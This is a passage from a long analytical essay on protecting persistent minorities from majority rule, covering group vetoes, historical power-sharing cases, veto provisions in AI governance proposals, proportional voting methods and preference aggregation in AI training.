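A supermajority rule can protect a small group only by letting any other group of the same size block proposals too. A group veto instead requires the consent of a particular group, so even a very small group can block a proposal. The earlier charter, for example, would badly harm 20 people out of 100. If it needed a majority of all voters and a majority of those 20, ten of them could stop it by voting no, and ordinary laws would be no harder to pass.

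The drawback of a group veto is that someone has to choose the protected groups beforehand. The veto also violates the anonymity condition in May's theorem, because the result can change if a member of the protected group swaps votes with an outsider.

### Calhoun's concurrent majority

The best-known American argument for group vetoes comes from John C. Calhoun, a South Carolina senator and former vice president who died in 1850. He thought a national majority would organise as a party, take over every branch of government and exploit everyone else. His remedy was the "concurrent majority", under which the government can act only if each major interest in society consents. He argued in *A Discourse on the Constitution and Government of the United States* that the country already had a government of this kind.

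Whittington (2021), in *John C. Calhoun, Constitutionalism, and Slavery*, explains that under Calhoun's doctrine of nullification, a special convention in one state could declare a federal law void there, and only three-quarters of the states could overrule it. With 24 states in 1832, any seven could have kept a nullification in force. Calhoun expected such vetoes to produce compromise, because leaders who had to act and needed everyone's consent would find terms that all could accept.

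In 1832, South Carolina tried to nullify two federal tariffs. President Andrew Jackson threatened force, and in 1833 Congress passed a lower tariff that Calhoun helped to negotiate. The result resembles the compromise Calhoun had predicted, but Jackson's threat makes it hard to tell how much the veto contributed.

Whittington describes these vetoes as Calhoun's means of protecting slavery, which Calhoun called "a positive good". Calhoun later concluded that the division between slave and free states mattered more than any other, and wanted the South as a whole to have a veto over the federal government. Whittington thinks Calhoun's account of how parties overwhelm constitutional checks has held up better than his remedy, which seems more likely to cause gridlock. Group B could accept that account without sharing Calhoun's aims, but his example shows that a powerful group can also call itself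 a threatened minority.

### Lijphart's mutual veto

The political scientist Arend Lijphart made the modern case for vetoes in societies deeply divided by religion, ethnicity or language. Lijphart (2012) called majority rule in such places "not only undemocratic but also dangerous", because minorities that never share power may stop supporting the state. His example is Northern Ireland, where the Protestant majority's Unionist party won every election and formed every government from 1921 to 1972.

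His alternative, "consociational" democracy, has four main features: a governing coalition of all the main groups, proportional shares of seats and public jobs, autonomy for each group in its own affairs, and a mutual veto. In *Majority rule versus democracy in deeply divided societies* (1977), he called the veto "negative minority rule" because it lets a minority block decisions but not impose them. According to a 2020 thesis by Herenda, he expected groups to use their vetoes rarely and underestimated the dangers. His expectation was reasonable if each group values the shared government and fears retaliation, but a group that wants the government to fail has much less reason for restraint.

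### Cyprus, Northern Ireland and Bosnia

In *Power Sharing*, Wolff and Cordell list eight classic consociational systems. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and Belgium have had long periods of stability, while Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia have not. This is weak evidence about vetoes, because the countries differed in many other ways and the veto was only one part of each system.

When Cyprus became independent in 1960, about four-fifths of its people were Greek Cypriot and a little under one-fifth were Turkish Cypriot. The Greek Cypriot president and the Turkish Cypriot vice-president could each veto decisions on foreign affairs, defence and security. Parliament had 35 Greek Cypriot and 15 Turkish Cypriot members, and a tax law needed a majority of each group, so eight Turkish Cypriot members could block one. They did so in 1961 to press for the separate town councils and the share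 of government jobs that the constitution promised their community. In November 1963, President Makarios proposed 13 constitutional amendments, which would have abolished the president's and vice-president's vetoes. Fighting began within weeks, and power-sharing collapsed.

The vetoes were one of several causes of the breakdown. Britain, Greece and Turkey had settled the terms of independence, and many Greek Cypriots still wanted union with Greece. The vetoes also gave Turkish Cypriots little protection once the majority stopped following the constitution.

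Northern Ireland adopted its system in 1998. Members of its Assembly register as unionist, nationalist or other, and 30 of them can lodge a "petition of concern" against a proposal. The proposal then needs either a majority of the Assembly and of both unionists and nationalists, or 60 percent of the Assembly and 40 percent of each of those two groups. Members lodged 115 petitions between 2011 and 2016. The Democratic Unionist Party (DUP) held 38 of the 108 seats, so it could lodge a petition alone. In November 2015 it did so to block a motion for same-sex marriage, which members supported by 53 votes to 52. *Petitions of Concern*, a 2014 briefing for the Assembly, had discussed complaints that the procedure was unfair, slowed legislation and invited abuse.

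A 2022 law, which followed a political deal in 2020, requires signatures from at least two parties and a 14-day wait before a petition of concern can take effect. The DUP's position had already weakened when it won only 28 of 90 seats in the 2017 election. But limiting petitions did not remove the strongest veto, which is to leave the government. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party cannot govern without each other. The nationalist party Sinn Féin brought down the government in 2017, and the DUP did so in 2022. Northern Ireland had no functioning government for about five of the seven years after the 2017 collapse.

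The 1995 constitution that ended Bosnia's war gives Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs five seats each in the upper house of parliament. Three of a group's five members can declare that a bill threatens a "vital interest" of their people, and the bill then needs a majority in each group to pass. Another rule lets 10 of the 14 lower-house members from the Serb-majority region defeat any bill without making that claim. Levy and O'Flynn (2024) report that group vetoes have often led to severe deadlock in both Bosnia and Northern Ireland.

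According to an article co-written by the political scientist Allison McCulloch, all of Bosnia's parties agree that the veto rules should change, but they cannot agree on how. Serb parties reject any change they think would weaken their protection. Designers should therefore get a veto's terms right at the start, because the groups that hold it may be able to block later corrections.

### The arithmetic of deadlock

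If five groups each have a veto, and each independently accepts a given proposal with probability 0.8, the chance that all five accept it is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33 percent. The table compares this rule with one under which a proposal still passes if a single group refuses.

| Number of groups | Chance that all accept | Chance that at most one refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64 percent | 96 percent |
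| 3 | 51 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 | 33 percent | 74 percent |
| 10 | 11 percent | 38 percent |

To pass 80 percent of proposals with five vetoes, each group would have to accept about 96 percent of them.

The share of proposals that pass depends heavily on the assumption that groups object independently. If all five groups dislike the same fifth of proposals, the other 80 percent pass. If each dislikes a different fifth, nothing passes, even though every proposal has the support of four groups. Calhoun would add that people can rewrite a rejected proposal. If three successive versions each have a 33 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one will pass is about 70 percent, but negotiating three versions takes time.

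Vetoes also strengthen status quo bias, which helps B against the original charter but would be dangerous for safety rules that need frequent updates.

### Choosing the terms

Choosing which groups qualify is probably the hardest part. Hobbs (2017), in *Democratic Theory and Constitutional Design*, focuses on communities that share an inherited identity, such as ethnicity or culture, and that the wider society excludes in some way. This definition would rule out slaveholders and people who share only an opinion about AI. But a list based on ethnicity leaves people out. For example, only Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs can sit in Bosnia's upper house. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged this rule at the European Court of Human Rights and won in 2009.

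A designer could instead give a veto to groups that pass the test for persistent minorities, and repeat the test every ten years. The test would still miss people who lose permanently because of a single irreversible vote, so a supermajority requirement would have to protect them.

Someone also has to speak for each group. If B's consent requires a majority of its 40 members, 21 people can block a charter that the other 79 support. If B's party leaders hold the veto instead, even fewer people can. Leaders may also gain votes by seeming tougher than their rivals, and *The Use and Abuse of Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Systems* (2017) notes the common criticism that vetoes reward extremism. For permanent decisions, a ballot of the group's members would be safer, but it requires a register of members, which a hostile government could use against them.

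The subjects a veto covers are easier to settle in advance. Bosnia's constitution does not define "vital interest", so politicians can argue that almost anything is one. A veto over AI could apply only to decisions that are permanent or that threaten the losers' equal standing. The list and referral process suggested earlier could determine which decisions qualify.

A veto can also delay a decision without ending it. In Belgium, three-quarters of either the French-speaking or the Dutch-speaking members of a parliamentary chamber can ring the "alarm bell" on a bill that could seriously damage relations between the communities. This suspends the bill and gives the cabinet 30 days to seek a solution. Apart from the prime minister, the cabinet has equal numbers of French- and Dutch-speaking ministers. A paper published by Adalah, a legal centre for Arab citizens of Israel, calls this a "soft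 veto" and argues that it encourages mediation and is harder to abuse. It adds that Belgium's communities need vetoes less because they already control their own education and cultural affairs. Even a soft veto can be disruptive. Herenda connects the alarm bell with the fall of a government in 2010.

A delay, like repeated votes, would not stop a stable majority such as A. So a veto over permanent decisions has to be final, while a veto over reversible decisions could just suspend them.

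The remaining problem is that a minority could threaten to block something harmless to win an unrelated favour. Suppose the society wants to renew an AI system that finds errors in hospital records, which is worth 10 to each member of A and 1 to each member of B. If the renewal were blocked, B would lose 40 in total and A would lose 600. If B could veto the renewal, its leaders could demand that A give up something worth almost 600 to it on another subject. Limiting the veto to permanent decisions would prevent this, but B could still bargain in the same way over a permanent decision it would otherwise accept.

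Levy and O'Flynn suggest "umpires" who would vet the use of vetoes. An umpire could require the group to name the harm it expects and the change to the proposal that would remove it, and could reject demands unrelated to that harm. Asking for compensation for a loss caused by the proposal would be legitimate. But it can be hard to tell which demands are legitimate. In Cyprus, Turkish Cypriot members blocked taxes to try to obtain unrelated rights that the constitution already gave them.

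Both sides would also have to trust the umpire. Bosnia's Constitutional Court can review disputes about vital interests, and three of its nine seats are reserved for foreign judges chosen by the president of the European Court of Human Rights. B might accept such an outsider as the charter's umpire more readily than a judge appointed by A.

### Which limits on majorities help democracy

In *When Should the Majority Rule?*, Harvard political scientists Levitsky and Ziblatt (2025) offer a test for when a minority should be able to stop a majority. They think a majority must not be able to take away individual liberties, such as free speech and the right to vote, or undermine the democratic process. They also think that whoever wins the most votes should govern and that legislative majorities should be able to pass ordinary laws. In their view, limits on majorities enhance democracy when they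 protect liberties or the democratic process, but subvert it when they let a minority win elections or permanently block ordinary laws.

By this test, B should not have a veto over chip export rules or a ban on superintelligence that a later parliament could repeal. It could have one over the charter, which would end later votes on how to run public institutions, and over a model constitution that threatened its freedom of religion. The DUP's petition against same-sex marriage fails the test, since Levitsky and Ziblatt count the choice of a marriage partner among the liberties that majorities should leave alone.

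The test does not directly cover irreversibility. A licence to publish a dangerous model's weights might restrict nobody's liberties and leave elections intact, so a majority could grant it by an ordinary vote, even though nobody could recall the copies. A designer of rules for AI decisions should therefore add irreversibility as a separate ground for limiting majorities.

Levitsky and Ziblatt would protect liberties and elections with independent courts and demanding rules for constitutional change, such as approval by two-thirds of both houses or by two successive parliaments. They don't argue for giving named groups a veto, and they point out that many existing limits on majorities have protected powerful groups, including American slaveholders and their successors. The political scientist Barry Weingast defends such limits because powerful minorities may destroy a democracy that threatens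 their vital interests, as Chilean landowners helped to do by supporting the 1973 coup.

Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden place relatively few limits on majorities and are among the world's most stable democracies. In 2024, the advocacy group Freedom House gave each at least 97 out of 100 for freedom. Levitsky and Ziblatt suggest that the stakes of politics are lower in rich countries, partly because inequality is modest and people's identities cut across one another. This explanation is convincing for ordinary politics, but it weakens their reply in the charter example, where the stakes are very high and the same division recurs in vote after vote. The five countries show that most laws don't need a group veto, but they don't show that B can safely do without one on the charter.

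### Vetoes in two proposals for governing AI

International proposals for AI often give vetoes to states. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as an extinction risk. The treaty would prohibit training AI systems with more than 10^24 calculations and require monitoring of training runs above 10^22.

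An Executive Council would oversee the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members. Both would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that adjusts the limits. Scher and colleagues expect that other powerful states may negotiate seats. Until then, the Council could invite other countries to join its debates but not to vote. Keeping the Council small makes it easier to change the rules. If each member independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.8, two members will both accept it 64 percent of the time, while five members will all accept it only 33 percent of the time.

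The head of the technical body could change some limits at once if waiting would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after 30 days without the Council's approval. So either country could end an emergency restriction by refusing to approve it. Either could also keep the ban in force by refusing to raise the limits, even if everyone else thought the ban was safe to lift.

If a veto blocked updates to the treaty, its limit on calculations would become looser in effect as AI methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of calculations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If this continued for three years, an unchanged limit would allow systems as capable as those that needed 27 times as many calculations at the start. The treaty would restrict research that produces such gains, but progress outside its control could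 still weaken it. A country that wanted looser rules might therefore get them over time just by vetoing tighter ones.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose AI chips with built-in security processors that enforce shared rules. A small number of major states or blocs, called approvers, would all have to sign every change to the rules, so any one of them could block it. Each set of rules would expire, perhaps after three months, and chips without new instructions would lock. A majority could extend the current rules so that one approver couldn't shut down the system by refusing to sign new ones.

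If five approvers each agree with probability 0.8, new rules would pass about 33 percent of the time and an extension about 94 percent. This makes a shutdown unlikely, but existing rules would often survive after most approvers wanted to replace them. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the approver most willing to take risks would largely determine how cautious the system was. They also warn that with only three approvers, two could refuse to extend the rules and make demands of the third.

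| Question | Draft treaty | Chip proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who could block new rules? | The United States or China | Any approver |
| What would happen then? | The existing limits would remain | A majority could extend the existing rules; otherwise the chips would lock |
| Who would have no veto of their own? | Every other country, at first | States that are not approvers, although a bloc of smaller ones could share a veto |

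Aarne and Petrie also consider letting a fixed number of states, rather than all of them, approve changes. They expect powerful states to insist on enough votes to block changes alone, because the others could otherwise write rules that slow down the chips a particular country uses. This is the same problem as with the charter, but between countries, and states are better placed than B to refuse to join without protection.

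### People inside a state with a veto

Giving a state a veto protects whoever controls its government. Calhoun's plan is the starkest example. A response published with Whittington's essay raises the question of why Calhoun thought slaveholders deserved protection as a minority but slaves did not. In 1830, more than half of South Carolina's people were enslaved. A state veto would have protected their enslavers from the national majority, which was more likely than the state government to free them.

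If the society in the charter example had a seat on the Executive Council, A would control the veto because A chooses the government. B's members could consistently lose votes at home and also have no voice abroad. Their government might agree to a treaty that harmed them, or veto an international rule that would stop it from using AI to monitor their places of worship.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that chips could fall back on a permanent set of basic rules, which they compare to a bill of rights. These rules would always permit small-scale computing, so no government could use the system to censor every small AI model. They admit that this would be technically very difficult at first. The rules would also do more to protect people's ability to use computers than to protect them from a government that uses AI against them.

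Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their treaty's powers to inspect AI facilities and track researchers, but reply that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. They may be right that the second danger is greater, but even if the treaty prevented it, a repressive government could still misuse those powers against a minority. They suggest international controls, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards. On a two-member Council, however, either government could veto new controls on itself.

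A democratic state could require its representatives to get B's consent before agreeing to any permanent international rule. That would not help B if the government vetoed a rule that B needed. To guard against such vetoes, the treaty would have to include minimum protections from the start, when states that want its other benefits have a reason to accept them. In China, minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans cannot choose independent representatives to give or refuse consent, so their protection would depend almost entirely on what other governments demanded before signing.

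## Voting methods that let minorities win some decisions

A veto lets group B block proposals that harm it, but not pass the ones it wants. If A outvotes B every year on school timetables, public holidays and park budgets, giving B a veto on all three would mostly produce deadlock. Some voting methods instead let a minority win a few of these decisions while giving every voter the same ballot. Hyland (1995) argues in *Democratic Theory* that political equality demands this, because a thoroughly proportional way of making decisions would maximise equality between citizens and majority rule does not.

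### Drawing one ballot at random

Saunders proposed lottery voting to settle the dispute between economizers and aesthetes. Everyone votes for their preferred option, and an official draws one ballot at random to decide. With 100 voters, each has a 1 percent chance of deciding, so an option with 40 votes has a 40 percent chance of winning.

The method gives B a chance of winning each vote, but it doesn't guarantee any wins. Over ten votes, B would win four on average and have about a 0.6 percent chance of winning none (0.6 to the tenth power). Saunders accepts that an unlucky group could keep losing, because it would still have a real chance of winning the next vote.

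Under lottery voting, an official draws one ballot at random and that ballot decides the outcome, so voters gain nothing by lying on the ballot. Each person a group persuades also raises its chance of winning. If a debate shrinks a majority from 90 percent to 60, the majority still wins under majority rule, but under lottery voting the minority's chance rises from 10 percent to 40.

One weakness of this method is that a group has less reason to offer a compromise when it might get everything it wants. Another is that a group that loses can try again. With 10 percent support and a vote every year, it would have about a 65 percent chance of winning at least once in ten years. Saunders suggests protecting each result for a period that voters choose when they vote on the question. Since nobody would know who would win, they would have reason to choose a moderate period. He would also let courts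 strike down unjust policies, and perhaps require an option to have 10 percent support before it could win. Even with these safeguards, he recommends the method mainly for conflicts of interest in which a persistent minority would otherwise always lose and no option is terrible.

### Saving votes for the questions that matter

Storable votes let people show how much they care about each question. Each voter has one regular vote on every question and a stock of bonus votes. She decides how many bonus votes to add each time and saves the rest for later. The side with more votes wins.

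*Minorities and Storable Votes* (Casella, Palfrey and Riezman, 2008) gives an example with 55 people who want three proposals to pass and 45 who want all three to fail. Passing the third is worth 1 to each supporter, and defeating it is worth 3 to each opponent, so defeating it would be better overall, but majority rule passes it. The 45 can't trade votes to stop it, because the 55 already win everything and have no reason to trade. With storable votes, the 45 can save their votes for the third proposal.

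The method guarantees the minority nothing, since the majority has more votes and can win any question it cares enough about. Suppose A and B vote on two questions, each person has two bonus votes, and the members of each group agree on which question matters more. A has a total of 240 votes and B has 160. In the equilibrium that Casella and colleagues describe, where neither group could do better by changing its plan, B would win a quarter of the questions on average. But if one member of B joined A, A could cast 122 votes on each question and B could cast at most 117 on either, so B would always lose. Pooling votes over more than two questions would make it harder for A to shut B out.

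B's members also have to concentrate their bonus votes on the same question. If the 40 members had different priorities, they would scatter their bonus votes across both questions and almost never beat 60 people doing the same. So storable votes help a language minority that agrees on the importance of schools much more than a group whose members care about different things.

Casella and colleagues tested the method with 167 students at three American universities. Most committees had three members who wanted every proposal to fail and two who wanted every proposal to pass. A computer gave each student a value from 1 to 100 for each proposal, and students earned that amount when the vote went their way. In each of 15 to 30 rounds, students joined a new committee and voted on two proposals, and each student had two bonus votes to use.

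| | Group members shared priorities | Group members had separate priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Votes the minority won | 22 to 26 percent | About 15 percent |
| Minority member's earnings, compared with a majority member's | 32 to 44 percent | 16 to 20 percent |
| Change in total earnings compared with majority rule | +2 points | −10 points |

The last row uses a scale on which random decisions score 0 and the best possible decisions score 100. Under majority rule, the minority would have won nothing. Its gains therefore lowered the committees' scores only slightly where priorities matched, and more where they didn't. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006), an earlier experiment, also found that results came close to the theory's predictions even though participants did not follow the theoretically best strategies.

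*Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections* (Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues, 2008) estimated how giving each voter a single bonus vote might have changed real contests. The study collected people's preferences and resampled them to simulate many elections. When the minority felt especially strongly, it had a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and when it won, the total benefit to everyone was 85 to 95 percent likely to rise. Nobody cast a bonus vote that counted, so the study can't show how parties would have campaigned for bonus votes.

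A party could try to make its opponents waste their stored votes. Party A could propose something party B hates, wait for B to use up its votes, and the following month introduce the measure A really wants. Publishing the list of questions before voting starts would make this harder.

### Making extra votes more expensive

Quadratic voting also lets people concentrate their votes. Every voter gets the same number of credits, and the number needed for a question is the square of the votes cast on it, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Somebody who cares a great deal can still cast many votes on one question, but she gives up a lot of influence elsewhere. Democratic members of Colorado's House of Representatives used the method in 2019 to decide which spending bills to prioritise.

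Suppose each person in the example society has 100 credits to spend on votes across ten questions and can buy fractions of a vote. If A's members spend 10 credits on each question, each gets about 3.2 votes per question, for a group total of about 190. B's members can win four questions by putting 25 credits into each, which gives each member 5 votes per question and the group 200. If they spread their credits over five questions, they would have only about 179 votes on each and lose. With ten storable votes per person and A spreading its votes evenly, B could win six. Under the credit system, each extra vote on a question takes more credits than the last, which limits how many questions a concentrated group can win against a larger one.

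B's four wins depend on A not knowing which questions B has chosen. If A finds out, it can move credits to those questions, outvote B on all four and win the rest with a handful of credits. People can also cheat by controlling several accounts. One person who spends 100 credits on a question gets 10 votes, while ten people who spend 10 credits each get about 32. The method therefore needs a reliable register of voters and protection against buying other people's credits.

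### Keeping count across a series

In 2020 the computer scientist Martin Lackner introduced "perpetual voting", in which a group makes a series of decisions under a rule that takes earlier results into account. One fairness test he proposed is whether everyone gets their way at least once within a limited period.

A simple rule of this kind starts everyone with a weight of 1, adds 1 to a person's weight after every loss, and resets it to 1 after a win. A wins the first vote by 60 to 40. B's members then have a weight of 2 each and win the second by 80 to 60. The two groups would keep taking turns, so B would win five votes out of ten, which is more than its 40% share of the population.

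Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, look for rules that give larger groups more wins. One of them, Sequential Phragmén, adapts a method that a Swedish mathematician proposed in the 1890s for electing members of parliament. It works as follows:

1. Everybody starts with a load of 0.
2. Each decision creates a load of 1, which the supporters of the winning option share. Supporters with the lightest loads take it on first.
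3. Before each decision, the rule calculates how heavy the supporters' loads would become if their option won.
4. The option with the lowest figure wins.

In the first vote between A and B, a win would add 1/60, or about 0.017, to the load of each A member, and 1/40, or 0.025, to that of each B member, so A wins. In the second vote, another win would bring A's members to about 0.033, while a first win would bring B's members to 0.025, so B wins. After five votes, A has three wins, B has two, and everybody has a load of 0.05. The pattern then repeats, so B wins four of every ten votes.

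Chandak and colleagues prove that this rule guarantees groups a minimum share of decisions. If a group agrees on some number of questions, a share of that number proportional to the group's size must be decisions that each suit at least one of its members. B makes up 40 percent of voters, so it gets at least four decisions if its members agree on all ten questions and at least two if they agree on only five. Unlike a veto, the guarantee covers any set of voters who agree, so nobody has to decide beforehand which groups qualify.

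The phrase "at least one of its members" is a weakness, though, because different decisions could please different people. In one of the paper's examples, six out of ten voters agree on every question, but each of them gets their way on only five of ten decisions. Two other rules do better here but need more information. Proportional approval voting needs everybody's views on every question in advance, which is impossible for AI decisions that nobody has thought of yet.

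The other rule, the method of equal shares, requires only that the number of decisions be known in advance. It gives each person an equal budget and charges the supporters of every winning option. In the example society, A could pay for the first six decisions and would then run out, leaving B to win the last four. B wins as many decisions as under Sequential Phragmén, but would win none if the series ended after six. Sequential Phragmén's guarantee holds at every point in the series, so it is the better choice when the series might end early.

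These rules also reward dishonest voting. Suppose everyone wants a new bridge, but B's members pretend to oppose it. The bridge still wins, and A's members take on the whole load. B then wins the next disputed question, which it would have lost if it had voted honestly. The rules also count every decision equally, so A could propose several minor questions and let B use up its wins on them.

For ten yearly votes, the methods compare as follows:

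| Method | B's wins in ten votes | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | 0 | Both groups vote as blocs |
| Lottery voting | 4 on average, with a 0.6 percent chance of none | None about strategy |
| Storable votes, in five pairs of questions | 2.5 on average, with a 3 percent chance of none | Each group agrees on its priorities |
| Quadratic voting | 4 | A spreads its credits evenly |
| Sequential Phragmén | 4 | Everyone votes honestly |

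### A trial in Aarau

*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (Pournaras, 2025) describes how the Swiss city of Aarau used a proportional method in 2023 to let residents divide 50,000 francs among local projects. Residents suggested more than 161 ideas, and 33 reached the ballot. Each voter divided 10 points among at least three projects. The city chose the winners with the method of equal shares, which in effect gave each of the 1,703 voters control of about 29 francs. A project costing 5,000 francs needed at least 171 supporters who had not yet spent their shares.

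Researchers surveyed 3,593 people before the vote and 808 afterwards, and compared the result with what standard majority counting would have chosen. Pournaras reports that the proportional method funded more projects, spread them more evenly across the city and favoured welfare, education and culture. People, including some whose projects lost, preferred it and thought it fairer.

This is encouraging evidence that ordinary voters can use such a method. But only about 12 percent of eligible residents voted, the second survey had fewer than half as many respondents as the vote had voters, and Pournaras is an enthusiastic advocate of the method. The decision was also easy to share between groups, since the city could fund a playground and a concert from the same budget, and anyone disappointed lost very little.

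### One permanent vote

If the charter is the only question, Sequential Phragmén gives the same result as majority rule, because neither group has won an earlier vote. Putting the charter into a longer series helps B only if it comes up when B is due to win. In the sequence above, A wins the first, third, sixth and eighth votes and B wins the second and seventh, with ties in between. If A controls the timetable, it will schedule the charter for a vote it is due to win. B could then win four of the ten votes and still live under the charter permanently.

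Storable votes and credits have a related problem if the charter ends later votes. Leftover votes or credits would be worthless, so everyone spends all of them on the charter. With ten storable votes each, A wins by 600 to 400. With 100 credits each, everyone buys 10 votes and the result is the same. B's members have twice as much at stake as A's, but they can't show it because everyone has already spent the maximum.

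An older version of quadratic voting, in which people buy votes with money, avoids that limit. If people buy votes in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose, B buys 800 for every 600 that A buys, and the charter fails. But this works only if money is worth the same to everyone. If A's members were rich enough to buy twice as many votes, they would win by 1,200 to 800. A society might also reasonably refuse to sell influence over its permanent institutions.

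Lottery voting gives B a 40 percent chance of stopping the charter in a single vote. But A could propose the charter again each year, as it could under a supermajority rule, and the charter would have about a 94 percent chance of passing within three votes.

Small factions are an even greater danger. If one person in 100 wants to put an AI system in charge of everyone else on terms that the other 99 find horrifying, lottery voting gives that person a 1 percent chance of permanently deciding everyone's future. If the vote were held every year, the chance of this happening within 50 years would be about 39 percent. Saunders's 10 percent threshold would exclude this faction, but a faction ten times its size would have a 10 percent chance in each vote. His condition that no option should be terrible is therefore essential, and a permanent handover that most people oppose does not meet it.

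### Splitting the charter into parts

The society can sometimes split a single decision into a series of votes. Suppose the society votes separately on whether to give an AI system lasting authority over each of ten institutions. Each A member would gain 1 per institution. Each B member would lose 8 if the system ran the schools, 8 if it ran the courts, and 0.5 for each of the other eight, which adds up to the original loss of 20. Under a proportional rule, B wins four of the ten votes.

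| Institutions B keeps out of the system | Gain to each A member | Loss to each B member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as under the original charter | 10 | 20 | −200 |
| Schools, courts and two others | 6 | 3 | +240 |
| Four that matter little to it | 6 | 18 | −360 |

Splitting the charter can therefore turn a harmful change into a beneficial one, or make it worse. B has to win the right four votes, but Sequential Phragmén counts all wins equally, however much they matter. If A controls the order, it can put the schools first and win that vote. B could protect the courts by abstaining on minor institutions, so that it had no earlier wins when the vote on the courts came. Storable votes would let B choose its priorities more directly, but would not guarantee that it got them.

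The parts of the charter also have to be independent of each other. Schools outside the system would be of little use to B if the system ran the police and the budget and could close the schools. A could argue that the parts work only together and should go to a single vote. Saunders recommends one vote on policies that are pointless without each other, so someone neutral would have to judge whether the charter fits that description. Even if the charter were split, each part would still be permanent.

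### Averaging preferences in AI training

AI systems that learn from people's preferences make very many small decisions, so proportional methods should suit them well, but standard training is closer to majority rule. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and developers train a second model to predict which answer people prefer, then use its predictions to adjust the first. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites a proof that pooling everyone's comparisons in this way amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count and can give minorities too little weight. The Borda count gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it, so with only two possible answers it picks the majority's. If 60 percent of people prefer one kind of answer to a recurring question, a model trained this way will tend to give it every time,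 and the other 40 percent would never get the answer they wanted.

Averaging people's values can also disadvantage a minority, though less obviously. In 2018, researchers used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in an accident, to estimate the weight each person gave to features such as age. They then averaged these weights across the whole population. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Michael Feffer, Hoda Heidari and Zachary Lipton considered this method with two groups whose members agree among themselves. They found that the minority wins less than its proportional share of the cases on which the groups disagree, and that its share falls as the disagreement grows.

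A simple version shows why. Draw each group's values as an arrow of equal length, with an angle θ between them. The weighted average of 60 A arrows and 40 B arrows points somewhere in between, at an angle φ from A's, where:

tan φ = 0.4 sin θ / (0.6 + 0.4 cos θ)

If the disputed cases are spread evenly across the angle between the two arrows, B wins the fraction φ/θ of them.

| Angle between the groups' values | Share of disputed cases B wins |
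|---|---|
| 60 degrees | 39 percent |
| 90 degrees | 37 percent |
| 120 degrees | 34 percent |
| 150 degrees | 26 percent |
| 180 degrees | 0 percent |

When the two groups want exactly opposite things, as A and B do about the charter, including B's preferences shortens the average arrow but doesn't change its direction, so the averaged system behaves as if B did not exist.

People can also misreport their values. A has more members, so whatever B reports, A can exaggerate in the other direction until the average points exactly where A wants. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton found that whenever the two groups' reports settle into a stable pattern, the majority wins every disputed case.

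### Proportional and updatable AI systems

With the same survey data, Chandak and colleagues instead trained a separate model on responses from each country, let each model vote on new accident scenarios, and combined the votes with their proportional rules. For comparison, they trained a single model on an equal number of responses from every country. Where the countries' views differed, the proportional rules satisfied the countries more equally than the single model did. But each country's model still pooled everyone in that country. If B were a minority within a country, its views could be lost before the voting began, much as B has no voice when only its government holds an international veto.

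*The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes two designs for such systems. A designer can combine people's preferences once into a single scoring rule and apply it to every case, or combine them again for each case. The single rule is easier to publish and check, and it does not have to ignore minorities. The paper describes a 2025 method by Lederer that produces one collective ranking. Each group agrees with a share of the ranking's comparisons between pairs of options that is roughly proportional to the group's size, so B would agree with about 40 percent of them. But those comparisons might not be on the subjects B cares about most, and a published ranking that nobody revises could lock in today's balance of opinion.

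Freedman's method first learns a small set of dimensions along which people's values differ, and describes each person by the weight they give to each dimension. For each decision, the AI system proposes several answers, and a jury of simulated people with these weights ranks them and elects one. Developers can later ask new people a few questions, estimate their weights and add them to the jury without retraining the whole system.

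Freedman tested the method on simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose values she specified using six moral dimensions such as care, loyalty and purity. After 20 comparisons from each person, the method correctly predicted which of two answers that person would prefer 86 to 91 percent of the time. She then drew juries of 30 people 200 times and had them answer questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The choice of rule mattered most for juries with the most disagreement. Juries from a single century usually chose the same answer under every rule, but juries that mixed the three centuries did so on only one question out of three.

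Anyone using the method also has to choose how long to keep old jurors. Keeping them for more periods makes the jury a larger and more accurate sample of opinion, but also a more outdated one. Freedman proves that if values change by at most δ per period and the jury covers the last ω periods, the error from old opinions is at most (ω − 1)δ/2. A jury drawn from the last five periods would therefore lag by at most two periods' change. The test doesn't show whether real people's values would be this easy to follow. The six dimensions also stay fixed, so if people came to care about something outside them, new jurors could not express it.

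An updatable system helps people who change their minds, but not necessarily a persistent minority. All four of Freedman's voting rules elect a single winner. If a jury has 18 members from group A and 12 from group B and two answers to choose between, A's answer wins every time, however often the developers replace the jurors. Freedman designed the voting rule as a replaceable part, so a developer could use a proportional one instead. The system would then have to record which jurors had already got their way, and pass B's unused claims to new jurors when the old ones left. That would require identifying which new jurors belonged to B.

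## Dividing resources and jurisdictions instead of deciding everything together

Under proportional voting, B can win four joint decisions out of ten, but A then has to live with those four and B with the other six. On many subjects, neither group needs to live with the other's choice. If A wants an AI system to teach its children and B wants human teachers, each can run its own schools. Separating decisions like this gives B a guaranteed share of decisions, resources or jurisdiction, which it keeps even when A outvotes it.

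### Giving each group its own domain

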